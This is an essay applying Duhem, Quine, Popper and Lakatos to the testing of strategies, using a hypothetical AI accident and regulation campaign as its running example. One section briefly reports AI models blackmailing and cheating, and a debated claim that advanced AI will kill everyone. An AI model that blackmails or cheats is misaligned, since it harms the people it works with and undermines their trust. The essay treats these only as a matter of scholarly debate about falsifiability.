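# Why Strategies Are Hard to Refute: Failed Predictions, Auxiliary Assumptions and the Case of AI Warning Shots

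## What a failed prediction shows about a strategy

A strategy is a plan for using available means to get a desired result, usually against opposition. Richard Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, defines military strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends. Campaigners, companies and governments have strategies in much the same sense. Each strategy contains a belief about cause and effect, for example that bombing the factories will make the enemy sue for peace, or that publishing the evidence will bring about a law. When the expected result does not arrive, the strategy's supporters can give up the belief, or keep it and blame something else. They can nearly always find something else to blame, and sometimes they are right to blame it.

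Several writers on military affairs now describe strategies as theories. Frank Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, calls a strategy's logic an untested hypothesis about how actions will achieve policy ends, and cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that "strategies are theories". Jeffrey Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, recalls defining strategy as a "theory of success" because the usual formula of ends, ways and means had turned strategic thinking into resource planning.

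Steve Heffington of the US National War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, puts the idea into a template for planners: action X will produce reaction Y because of reason Z. In Heffington's example, the United States sails a carrier group through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese military aircraft enter Taiwan's air defence zone. The voyage is supposed to show Beijing American resolve and so make later American threats more credible. Heffington points out that this plan assumes Chinese leaders will read the voyage as a sign of will rather than an empty display, will not attack the ships, and will apply the lesson to future threats. It also rests on the general assumption that coercion works through perceived will and perceived capability. If China grows bolder after the voyage, any of these assumptions could be the one that was wrong.

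### A core claim and its auxiliary assumptions

A strategy's core claim is the causal statement that its holders are least willing to give up. An auxiliary assumption is a supporting statement that they need to derive a definite prediction from the core claim.

Take an example from the debate about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger danger seriously. Imagine that an AI system causes a serious accident, and that a campaigner predicts legal limits on AI development as a result. Written out, the campaigner's reasoning looks like this:

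- **C, the core claim:** officials who see that AI can do great harm will restrain its development.
- **A1:** officials notice the event.
- **A2:** they blame it on AI, and not on a careless operator or a criminal.
- **A3:** they read it as a danger and not as an opportunity.
- **A4:** a policy is ready for them to adopt.
- **A5:** politics does not block that policy.
- **P, the prediction:** the government imposes binding limits on AI development within two years of the event.

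C alone does not imply P, because it concerns only officials who have seen the danger, and A1, A2 and A3 are needed to establish that there are any. An official who watches an AI system break into a power company's network might conclude that the country needs such a system before its rivals have one. In that case A3 is false and C does not apply. A4 and A5 are needed to get from officials who want to act to an enacted law, and the claim that this happens "within two years" depends mostly on them.

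The list is incomplete. We could add, for example, that the officials stay in office long enough, or that the courts let the limits stand. But five auxiliaries are enough to show the structure, so we can assume for the sake of argument that C and A1 to A5 together entail P.

### What follows when the prediction fails

Two years pass without binding limits. The reasoning then uses *modus tollens*, the logical rule that if one statement implies another and the second is false, the first is false too.

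1. If C and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A5, then P.
2. Not P.
3. Therefore it is not the case that C and A1 to A5 are all true.

At least one of the six is false. That is all that follows. Each of six statements can be true or false, which gives 64 possible combinations, and the failure of P rules out exactly one of them, the combination in which all six are true. Of the 63 that remain, C is true in 31. (The count is no guide to how likely C is, since some combinations are far more plausible than others.)

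Not every claim has this protection. Donald Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, which holds that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. If astronomers record many positions of a planet and the positions do not lie on such an ellipse, there is little room to deny that the law is false. But Gillies notes that Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity are not enough to derive where a planet will be. One must also assume, among other things, that only gravity acts on the planets and that the sun is far heavier than any of them. C needs added assumptions in the same way, while "Parliament will pass a licensing law by 1 January" is more like Kepler's law because it can be checked more directly.

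### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, worked out this difficulty for physics. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he discusses Otto Wiener's attempt to refute F. E. Neumann's proposition about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener deduced from the proposition that a certain arrangement of beams should produce bands of light and dark. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his deduction also relied on other propositions of optics, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposition by measuring brightness by potential energy instead. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms in the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker,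 who can take the watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time.

Duhem also observed that an experimenter needs assumptions both to derive a prediction and to establish whether it came true. The same is true of the campaigner, since someone has to decide whether a duty to report accidents, with fines attached, counts as a "binding limit". A defender of C can therefore deny that P failed, without giving up any of A1 to A5.

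Duhem confined the claim to physics. He thought a physiologist could cut a nerve root, observe whether the limb stopped moving but kept its feeling, and describe the result without relying on the theory under test. A physicist cannot do this, because reading the instruments requires theory.

Half a century later, the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine made a much wider claim in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that our statements about the world meet experience "only as a corporate body", and that this body is the whole of science. One can keep any statement "come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere, even if that means pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. Quine did not recommend such drastic changes. When an observation conflicts with their beliefs, people tend to change those beliefs as little as they can, and someone who finds no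 brick houses on Elm Street will normally revise a belief about Elm Street.

Gillies objects to the common practice of treating Duhem's and Quine's claims as a single "Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem's claim covers only some hypotheses, each tested with a limited group of assumptions, while Quine's covers all hypotheses and extends the group to everything anyone believes. Against including every belief, Gillies points out that the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus used a great many assumptions, but not the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. Duhem also thought that "good sense" could condemn a rescue of a hypothesis that logic permits. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light with one adjustment after another, then gave it up when Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Logic did not oblige Biot to give it up, but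 Duhem thought that holding out longer would have been unreasonable.

The moderate version of the Duhem–Quine problem is enough for discussing strategies. In this version, a failed prediction shows that something in a set of assumptions is false, but not which one. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes it as a problem of assigning credit and blame between central and auxiliary hypotheses. The problem applies to strategies too, although Duhem mistakenly restricted it to physics. As Gillies argues, experimenters can test some laws of physics on their own, while other sciences contain hypotheses that nobody can test that way. The problem affects any claim that yields no prediction on its own, including C.

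The problem is also easy to overstate. Glen Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Larry Laudan similarly accuses those who draw radical conclusions about science of sliding from a weak version of the underdetermination thesis to a strong one. The fact that logic does not identify the faulty assumption does not show that no evidence ever could.

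Two episodes in astronomy show how hard the choice can be, even for sensible people with plenty of evidence. By the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune in September 1846, less than one degree from the predicted spot (52 minutes of arc, by Gillies's account). Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Le Verrier tried the same repair, proposing a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and this time Newton's theory was at fault. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2.09, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, yielded 42.89. Gershman notes that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed, a belief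 that would have been hard to call foolish at the time because the same reasoning had worked so well for Neptune.

### The arithmetic of joint assumptions

How surprised should the campaigner be when P fails? Suppose that C is true, and that each of the five auxiliaries has a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest. (The figure is only an illustration.) The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

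So the derivation fails about two times in three even if the core claim is true, and even though each auxiliary is likely to be true. Raising the probability of each of the five auxiliaries from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the probability that all of them are true only to 0.59. With ten auxiliaries at 0.8, it falls to 0.11.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made a calculation of this kind about government programmes after studying a troubled federal one in Oakland, California. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the resulting book, *Implementation*, every programme has to obtain a series of clearances, and the probability of success falls sharply as the number of clearances grows, even in near-ideal conditions. Max Bazerman and Don Moore, two scholars of decision-making quoted on the blog Farnam Street, attribute the typical problems of multistage projects to people's tendency to overestimate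 the chance that several things will all go right.

The figure of 0.33 is the probability that all five assumptions hold. P could come true even if one of them fails, since limits might come for an unrelated reason, such as a trade union campaign to protect jobs. The figure also treats the assumptions as independent, which they surely are not. A disaster on live television makes officials more likely both to notice and to see a danger, and if all five assumptions held or failed together, the joint probability would be 0.8. But making one assumption more likely can make another less likely. Officials are more certain to notice a more impressive display of what AI can do (A1), but it may also make the technology look more tempting (A3). If each assumption failed in a different fifth of cases, the joint probability would be zero.

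The arithmetic is a fair defence of C after a failure only if the campaigner used the same arithmetic beforehand. To be 90 per cent sure of P by this route, a campaigner must give each of the five auxiliaries a probability of about 0.98, even with no doubt about C. A campaigner who promised limits with that much confidence, and afterwards explains that all five auxiliaries were doubtful, has changed the probabilities after seeing the result.

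### Why strategy is harder to test than physics

Several failures should mean more than one. If C is true and the derivation has an independent 0.33 chance of holding each time, it would fail ten times in a row in only about 2% of runs. A physicist can often get ten trials in a week, but strategists seldom get that many in a career. P. J. Maykish, in a passage that Hoffman cites, writes that war offers "little or no opportunity for hypothesis testing" before lives depend on the answer. The campaigner's prediction takes two years to test, so a decade has room for only five trials run one after another. Those trials would not be independent, because a legislature with no policy ready after one accident may well have none ready after the next.

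Unlike planets, opponents change course when they learn what others expect of them. Hoffman faults the Eisenhower administration's "New Look", which relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, for making no real allowance for the adversary's choices, and stresses that a strategy has to respond to the enemy's countermoves as it is carried out. In the AI example, the opponents might be companies that expect restrictions after the next accident and hire lobbyists now. A5 could then be true when the campaigner forms the plan and false two years later because of the plan. If the prediction fails, the campaigner has to ask whether the assumption was wrong to begin with or the strategy made it false, a question Wiener did not face about the kinetic energy of light.

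A strategy's auxiliary assumptions are also hard to measure. When Adams and Le Verrier blamed the assumed number of planets, observers could check by pointing a telescope at the predicted place. A3 concerns how officials read an event, which is a matter of private conversation and half-formed impressions, and the papers that might settle it can stay closed for decades. Often nobody has written these assumptions down. Heffington tells students that everyone who makes a strategy has a theory of success and that most do not know what theirs is. An assumption that nobody stated before the failure is a convenient excuse afterwards, because there is no earlier estimate to check it against.

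Finally, strategists tend to leave out the date and the threshold. P has a deadline of two years and requires *binding* limits, which makes it more exact than most strategic aims. "Officials will come to take AI seriously" has neither, so no state of the world at any given moment would refute it. George Kennan's theory of the Cold War, in Heffington's summary, was that the West would prevail "in the long run" if it held the key regions of the world and avoided being attacked or undermined. The Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, but on that wording its survival in 1960 or 1985 was not evidence against the theory. The collapse has not settled whose strategy was right either. Heffington credits Kennan's theory with the West's victory, while Hoffman notes that many credit Ronald Reagan's strategy of defeating communism instead of containing it.

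So a campaigner whose prediction has failed may be in the position Le Verrier was in with Neptune or the one he was in with Vulcan, and has fewer means of finding out which. There are four main views of what to make of someone who keeps the core claim anyway. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted people to say in advance what would refute their claims, and distrusted changes made only to accommodate a failed prediction. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, let scientists protect a core claim and judged the whole series of their changes by whether it led to new predictions that came true. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, divide the blame between the core claim and the auxiliary assumptions according to how likely each was beforehand and how well it fits the result. Psychologists ask why people and institutions hold on to a belief after a prediction based on it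 fails, whether or not they have good reason to.

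## Popper's view: do not rescue a theory after the fact

Karl Popper formed his view of failed predictions in Vienna in 1919, when students were arguing about Marx, Freud, Einstein and the psychologist Alfred Adler. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls that his friends admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. He once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and said his confidence came from his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted the earlier cases through the theory, and then counted each of them as support for it.

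Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can say the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory ruled out, and concluded that no behaviour could support them.

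Einstein's theory of gravity did rule out some possible observations. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly displaced away from it. Astronomers can photograph those stars during an eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare the distances between them in the two pictures. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919. Popper argues that the theory would have been refuted if the shift had definitely been absent.

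### What a claim forbids

Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The chapter *Falsifiability* in his *Logic of Scientific Discovery* turns this into a definition. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts some of the statements one could make about particular observable events. Popper calls the statements it contradicts its potential falsifiers. The theory's only claim is that these are false, so it makes no claim about the events it permits.

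Two years without binding limits would falsify the campaigner's prediction P, but almost nothing would falsify "A serious accident will make governments respond", since a hearing, a ministerial speech or a subsidy for AI companies would all be responses. Popper also holds that a successful prediction supports a theory only if someone who had never heard of the theory would have expected the prediction to fail. Legislatures often hold hearings after large accidents of any kind, so a hearing after an AI accident lends the campaigner's core claim almost no support.

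He adds in a footnote that people who want to test a theory must lay down the "criteria of refutation" beforehand by agreeing which observations would count against it. Otherwise, someone who already knows the result can choose a reading of the theory that fits it.

Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of belief, though he thought untestable ideas could still be valuable or true. Some later become testable, but people who hold an untestable idea cannot claim that the evidence supports it. Similarly, a strategy that rules out no outcome may be a good one, but its supporters should not cite its past successes as evidence for it.

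### Forecasts that cannot fail

Popper argued that astrologers protect themselves by making prophecies so vague that they can hardly go wrong. Policy experts often do the same without meaning to. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) discusses predictions of the form "all else equal, if we do this, that might happen". Outside a laboratory, all else is never equal, so a forecaster can always point to something that changed. And "might" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context, so the forecaster can claim to have foreseen the event if it occurs and to have only called it possible if it does not.

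Forecasters who made more definite predictions can still say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Saying "eventually" removes the deadline, so the campaigner's prediction no longer has a potential falsifier.

Popper's complaint also appears in arguments about AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct it at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems trained with present methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts the cases of blackmail and cheating by AI models, and they treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers train the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues, who are answering critics of their own company's work, object that such a theory only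 explains data after the fact.

The unequal treatment is not in itself an evasion, because if developers train for friendliness, both sides should expect to see it, and it tests neither theory. Popper would ask Yudkowsky and Soares to name in advance a result that their theory forbids in the AI systems of the next few years. He could ask the same of their critics, who attribute the bad behaviour to "human drives". Humans are capable of both kindness and murder, so that explanation would fit almost anything a chatbot did.

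### Four ways out of a failed prediction

Even when a theory makes a precise prediction, its holders can explain away a failure. Popper identified ways to do this by imagining an opponent who regards the laws of nature as human conventions. This opponent holds that no measurement can refute the laws of mechanics, because we call a clock accurate only if it obeys them. Popper found this position consistent and did not think he could disprove it. He also admitted that nobody can tell from a theory's wording whether it is refutable, because that depends on what its holders do when its predictions fail. He therefore decided never to save a theory by certain methods. He listed four of them, proposed a rule against each, and warned that there were more. All four have counterparts in strategy.

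After a failed campaign, a defender of the strategy can add an ad hoc hypothesis, usually that the campaign had too few resources. That may well be true, but if nobody says how much would have been enough, the defender can repeat it after the next failure, however much the government spent. Popper accepts a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. "With twice the aircraft, we would have halved their fuel production in six months" is a much better excuse by this standard, since a government could supply the aircraft and measure fuel production.

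A defender can also change a definition. Suppose a government threatens an enemy, the enemy attacks anyway, and a supporter of the policy explains that this was not real deterrence. If "real" deterrence means deterrence that works, the claim that deterrence works is true by definition and can't help anyone predict whether the next threat will work. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, makes this point about Quine's sentence on the brick houses of Elm Street. Someone who saves the sentence by using "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street keeps the words but no longer makes the same claim. Popper allows useful changes of definition if people treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh.

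It can be hard to establish who changed the definition. Richard Betts argues that supporters of "grand strategy", the idea of one long-term design for a state's policy, have to "rescue" it by definition, stretching the term to cover continual adaptation. Recordati answers in *Towards an Epistemology of Grand Strategy* that the critics attack it by definition, because they insist on a fixed master plan even though military writers have used "strategy" for a way of thinking since the late eighteenth century. Neither side can settle this by citing the meaning it prefers. A particular government's strategy is easier to judge if the government wrote down at the start what it meant.

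Another way to rescue a theory is to doubt the observer. In physics this means questioning the experimenter's competence or honesty, which Popper thinks is sometimes right, for instance with reports of occult phenomena. In war it means blaming the people who assess the damage, or the rival service that employs them. Popper's rule is to either accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment, and a commander who distrusts a damage report can likewise order another. But Popper lets a physicist dismiss a single measurement that nobody can repeat, and he counts a theory as falsified only when a reproducible effect contradicts it. These concessions do little harm in physics, but in strategy they would excuse almost every defeat, because nobody can fight the same war twice.

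Finally, the defender can blame whoever derived the prediction. Popper's example is the philosopher Hugo Dingler, who believed that somebody would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. A strategist can similarly say that nobody who understood coercion would have expected results so soon. Popper disregards appeals to derivations that nobody has yet produced. But the complaint is sometimes fair. Barnett and colleagues say that the Yudkowsky–Soares theory would most naturally lead us to expect to catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably deny that this follows, but to do more than deny it, they would have to say what does follow.

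### The adjustments Popper allowed

Popper thought scientists could sometimes keep a theory after a failed prediction, although people sometimes take him to have demanded that they drop it at the first failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he accepted the adjustment that led astronomers to Neptune, because it showed them where to look for a new planet. He also recognised that scientists keep a theory in trouble when they have no better rival. He contrasted the Neptune case with the later history of Marxism. Marxists had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that common ownership would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, some blamed counter-revolutionaries, without saying which actions had made the difference or what to expect next.

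Even in physics, it can be hard to tell a good adjustment from a bad one. Popper's example of a bad one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects contract in the direction of their motion. This explained why Michelson and Morley's experiment had failed to detect the earth's movement through the ether. Popper wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it did, and Popper conceded the mistake in a later note but maintained that the proposal was less testable than Einstein's theory.

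Suppose the campaigner's prediction fails and the campaigner replies that no bill was ready (A4 was false). This narrows the claim, because accidents in countries without a bill no longer count against it. The campaigner can make up for the loss by adding that limits will *not* follow where no bill is ready, so that a law improvised in the month after an accident would also count against the claim. "There was no political will" is a much worse reply if the only sign of political will is that the law passes, because then no failure to pass a law could count against the claim.

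### Can a defender always keep the theory?

Popper's rules do not solve the Duhem–Quine problem. Someone who agrees with Quine can call them arbitrary, because if anyone can keep any statement by adjusting others, refusing to do so looks like a matter of taste. Popper partly admits this when he calls his rules a decision.

Grünbaum questioned whether the required adjustments always exist. After P fails, the campaigner can simply drop A4. The core claim C then no longer implies P, and the contradiction is gone. This always works, but it leaves C with nothing to say about what happened. A real rescue needs a replacement assumption, A′, from which the actual result follows:

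C and A′ together imply not-P.

Logic guarantees a replacement assumption A′ only if we allow trivial choices, such as letting A′ be "not-P". If A′ must have some content of its own, the theory's defender has to find it case by case. According to Laudan, nobody has proved that suitable replacements always exist, and Quine conceded this for a time around 1962.

Grünbaum went further, arguing that no rescue was possible in one example from the geometry of physical space. *Falsification and grünbaum's Duhemian theses* (1990) rejects the example, and *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis* defends Quine's claim against Grünbaum's criticisms. The demand that a defender actually produce the replacement assumption does not depend on the geometry, but it is fairly easy to meet in politics, where assumptions about motives are easy to invent. For example, "Officials feared falling behind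 a foreign rival" could serve as A′.

Laudan's reply is more useful here because it applies even when a replacement is available. Quine's claim that we may keep any statement could mean that people are able to do so, which is true but uninteresting, or that doing so is reasonable, which he never showed. An assumption usually does more than produce the one prediction that failed. If the campaigner drops A2, that officials blame the accident on AI, they also lose the explanation of any earlier case in which officials blamed AI and acted, and those cases no longer support the theory. For Laudan, it is reasonable to keep a theory only if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for any known rival. Without a standard like this, he says, the theory that the earth is flat would be as well supported as the theory that it is round.

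Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, also offers a reply closer to Popper's own terms. He argues that scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions too, and use how well each has stood up to testing to decide what to blame when a prediction fails. An air force may have good evidence that its bombers can find a factory, but almost none about how the enemy cabinet will react when the factory burns. If the plan fails, the assumption about the cabinet is more likely to be the one at fault.

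### One event cannot contradict a probability

Popper's scheme suits claims that something will not happen, but careful strategists seldom make such claims. A campaigner who gives P a probability of 0.9 has ruled nothing out, since the forecast allows for failure one time in ten. Even five independent forecasts at 0.9 could all fail without contradiction, though the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. Popper accepted that probability statements are never strictly falsifiable, and proposed that physicists treat extremely improbable results as though the theory ruled them out. This works well for gases, which contain enormous numbers of molecules, but it helps little when the evidence is one parliament's response to one accident.

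Forecasting tournaments partly solve this problem by scoring people over many questions. Tetlock and colleagues describe one with more than 200 questions, which the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. It used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81 and a forecast of 0.33 receives about 0.11. These penalties separate good forecasters from bad ones over 200 questions, but mostly reflect luck over three or four.

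The difficulty is worse for an honest campaigner, who allows for all five auxiliary assumptions and so might forecast P at only 0.33. If P fails, the campaigner's confidence in C should presumably fall a little. Popper cannot say how much, because he denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable.

### The first test: was the condition of failure stated before the event?

Answering this question requires only a dated record of what the strategy's holders said would count as failure, and by when. If a forecast had a probability attached, the record should include it. If the holders stated a failure condition and events met it, they may still adjust the theory, but they have to admit the failure and state a new condition for the adjusted version. If they never stated one, their explanation of the failure may still be correct, since many honest people don't think to write one down. But that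 explanation needs other evidence to support it, and the strategy's apparent successes deserve the same suspicion.

The statement can also cover the auxiliary assumptions. Before any accident, the campaigner could write, "If two years pass without limits, although officials blamed AI and a bill was ready, I will give up the core claim. If no bill was ready, I will blame that." The second sentence would sound like an excuse if it first appeared after the failure, but it is part of the prediction if the campaigner writes it beforehand, alongside the first.

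## Lakatos's view: keep the core and judge the series of changes

Popper's test considers one prediction and what people said about it beforehand. Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought good scientists had never let a single failure decide much. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) recalls that Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when Newton published it, and that an experiment by the physicist Walter Kaufmann contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity in the year it appeared. Physicists were right to keep both theories. Lakatos suspected that if Popper had asked Newtonians what observation would make them give up Newton's theory, some would have had as much trouble answering as any Marxist.

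He therefore proposed judging a whole series of theories, each an altered version of the one before. He called such a series, together with the rules for making the alterations, a research programme.

### The core, the belt and the plan

The hard core of a programme is the set of statements that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Auxiliary assumptions, such as those about how the atmosphere bends light and how many planets there are, form a protective belt around the core. When a prediction fails, a rule that Lakatos calls the "negative heuristic" forbids members to use *modus tollens* against the core. They must look for the fault in the belt and change something there. For the campaigner, C is the hard core and A1 to A5 are the belt.

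This sounds like the policy Popper resolved never to adopt, but Lakatos allows it only as long as the changes to the belt keep leading to new facts. If the changes stop doing so, members may have to abandon the core. The core is irrefutable only because people have decided to treat it that way, and they can reverse that decision.

A programme also has a "positive heuristic", a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he had both move round their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets but ignored the pull between them, gave the sun and planets a size, let them spin, and finally allowed for the planets' pull on one another. Most of these changes were not responses to failed predictions. Newton knew that his early versions were false,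 and Lakatos thinks he also knew roughly how to improve them.

Few strategists have a plan like that, though a campaigner could say at the outset that the first version of the theory ignores lobbying by AI companies and that the second will account for it. If lobbyists then defeat a bill, the campaigner has already said what needs to change. Without such a plan, strategists base each change on the latest failure.

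### The planet that misbehaved

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos tells an invented story about how far a rescue can go. A physicist living before Einstein uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. The physicist proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling the first, and works out where it must be. It is too small for any existing telescope to detect, so an astronomer builds a bigger one, which finds no second planet. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no such field. Either somebody thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the affair, and nobody counts it against Newton's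 theory.

Newton's theory rules out the planet's odd path only if nothing else is acting on the planet, and nobody can observe the whole universe to confirm that. Claims about politics are even easier to defend this way, because a minister, a scandal or an election could always have interfered.

The physicist's excuses are still better than most political ones, because each gave astronomers something to look for and could turn out to be wrong. Later in the essay, Lakatos praises the series because every step predicted something new. He also writes that every prediction came true in the end, but in his story as told above, three predictions fail and none succeeds. By his own definitions, a programme must make new predictions and have some of them confirmed, so this series meets only half the requirement.

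### Progressive and degenerating changes

When people respond to a theory's failures by changing its auxiliary assumptions, they produce a series of theories T1, T2, T3 and so on. Each new theory must keep the successes of its predecessor. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory also predicts some unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. He requires a new prediction at every step, but these predictions only need to come true occasionally.

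A new fact, in this sense, is one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible. Another white swan doesn't count for someone who already thinks that all swans are white. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. By contrast, Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom gave a wrong formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit. Physicists who followed the theory replaced the term *m*² in the formula with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted the measurements but led to nothing else.

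Neptune and Vulcan show why the definition needs both halves. When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, it was as good a suggestion as Neptune had been. Both proposals predicted an unseen planet that astronomers could look for, so both would have satisfied Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions. But only Neptune existed, so a reader can tell from an adjustment's wording whether it predicts anything new, but not whether the prediction is correct.

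The failure to find Vulcan did not make Newton's whole programme a degenerating one, because one bad repair counts for little in a long series of good ones. Mercury's orbit remained one of the programme's many unsolved problems for decades. Lakatos holds that the orbit counted as a refutation of Newton's theory only once Einstein's theory explained it better. In his view, a theory is refuted only when a rival explains its successes and predicts further facts, some of which are confirmed.

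People usually call an adjustment ad hoc when it predicts nothing new. Lakatos extends the term to adjustments whose new predictions all fail. He puts the FitzGerald–Lorentz contraction in this second group, and so avoids Popper's mistake about it. Vulcan would belong there too. He also applies the term to changes that predict successfully but do not fit the programme's plan, because making a series of lucky patches is not the same as developing a theory.

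A campaigner whose prediction has failed could pass this test by adding an unrelated claim to the theory, such as that turnout will fall at the next election, and claiming progress when it does. Lakatos saw this problem and required the new claim to be connected to the old ones by more than the word "and". He admitted that this requirement brings back some of the judgement he had criticised in Duhem's appeal to simplicity and "good sense". In practice, applying it means checking whether the adjustment is the reason for expecting the new fact.

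Suppose two campaigners both hold C, and both see an accident pass without new limits. The first says that no bill was ready, and predicts that if a similar accident happens in a neighbouring country, where a bill is already in committee, limits will follow within two years. The accident happens and the limits follow. The second says that the accident was too small. When a larger one also brings no limits, the second campaigner says that it happened too far away, and when one close to home brings none, that it happened in an election year. Each of the second campaigner's explanations may be true, but none gave anyone a reason to expect the next result, and the campaigner could explain a fourth failure just as easily.

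### How long can a degenerating programme go on?

Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, Lakatos's standards were only "verbal ornaments", because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn demanded criteria that people could use at the time, not just in retrospect.

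Lakatos's own examples strengthen the objection. The theory that heat is the motion of tiny particles seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until in 1905 it explained why specks of dust jiggle in water. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements contradicted him, and he blamed impure samples. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had declared the claim baseless, though his colleague Marignac thought the question was still open. A time limit of forty years would have ended Prout's programme too soon, because his claim turned out to be close to the truth. Many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights, each of them nearly a whole number.

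Lakatos replied that his critics had confused judging a programme's record with advising people what to do next. He thought people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme in the hope that it would recover, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted that its record was poor and that staying was risky.

This leniency suits a physicist working alone better than a strategist, who risks other people's money and sometimes their lives. Lakatos thought editors should refuse papers that only restate a degenerating programme or explain away its failures, and that research foundations should refuse to fund it. Strategies nearly always need funding, so his leniency does not extend very far in politics. An official may go on believing that a failing strategy will recover, but the treasury can move the money elsewhere without showing that the core claim is false.

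Lakatos did ask for patience with new programmes, which may have little to show at first against an old and powerful rival. A campaign in its second year therefore deserves some patience, but this is harder to justify for one that has run for twenty years.

### Do states balance against power?

In December 1997 the *American Political Science Review* printed an article that tried to apply these standards to a claim about politics, together with five replies. The claim was Kenneth Waltz's, and his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) was the most influential book of the realist school. Realists think that states struggle for power and security because no government above them keeps order, a condition they call anarchy. Waltz inferred that states tend to *balance*: when one state grows too strong, others build up their forces or form alliances to check it. They do not normally *bandwagon*,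 or join the stronger side. He wrote that balancing prevails "wherever two, and only two, requirements are met", namely anarchy and states that wish to survive.

This was a bold claim, and the political scientist John Vasquez credited Waltz with making one that people could test. But Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that realists then kept changing the theory to explain away its flaws, would not say which version was the true one, and had produced few strong findings. His later book, *The Power of Power Politics*, gives the fullest account of the case and goes through the new concepts one by one.

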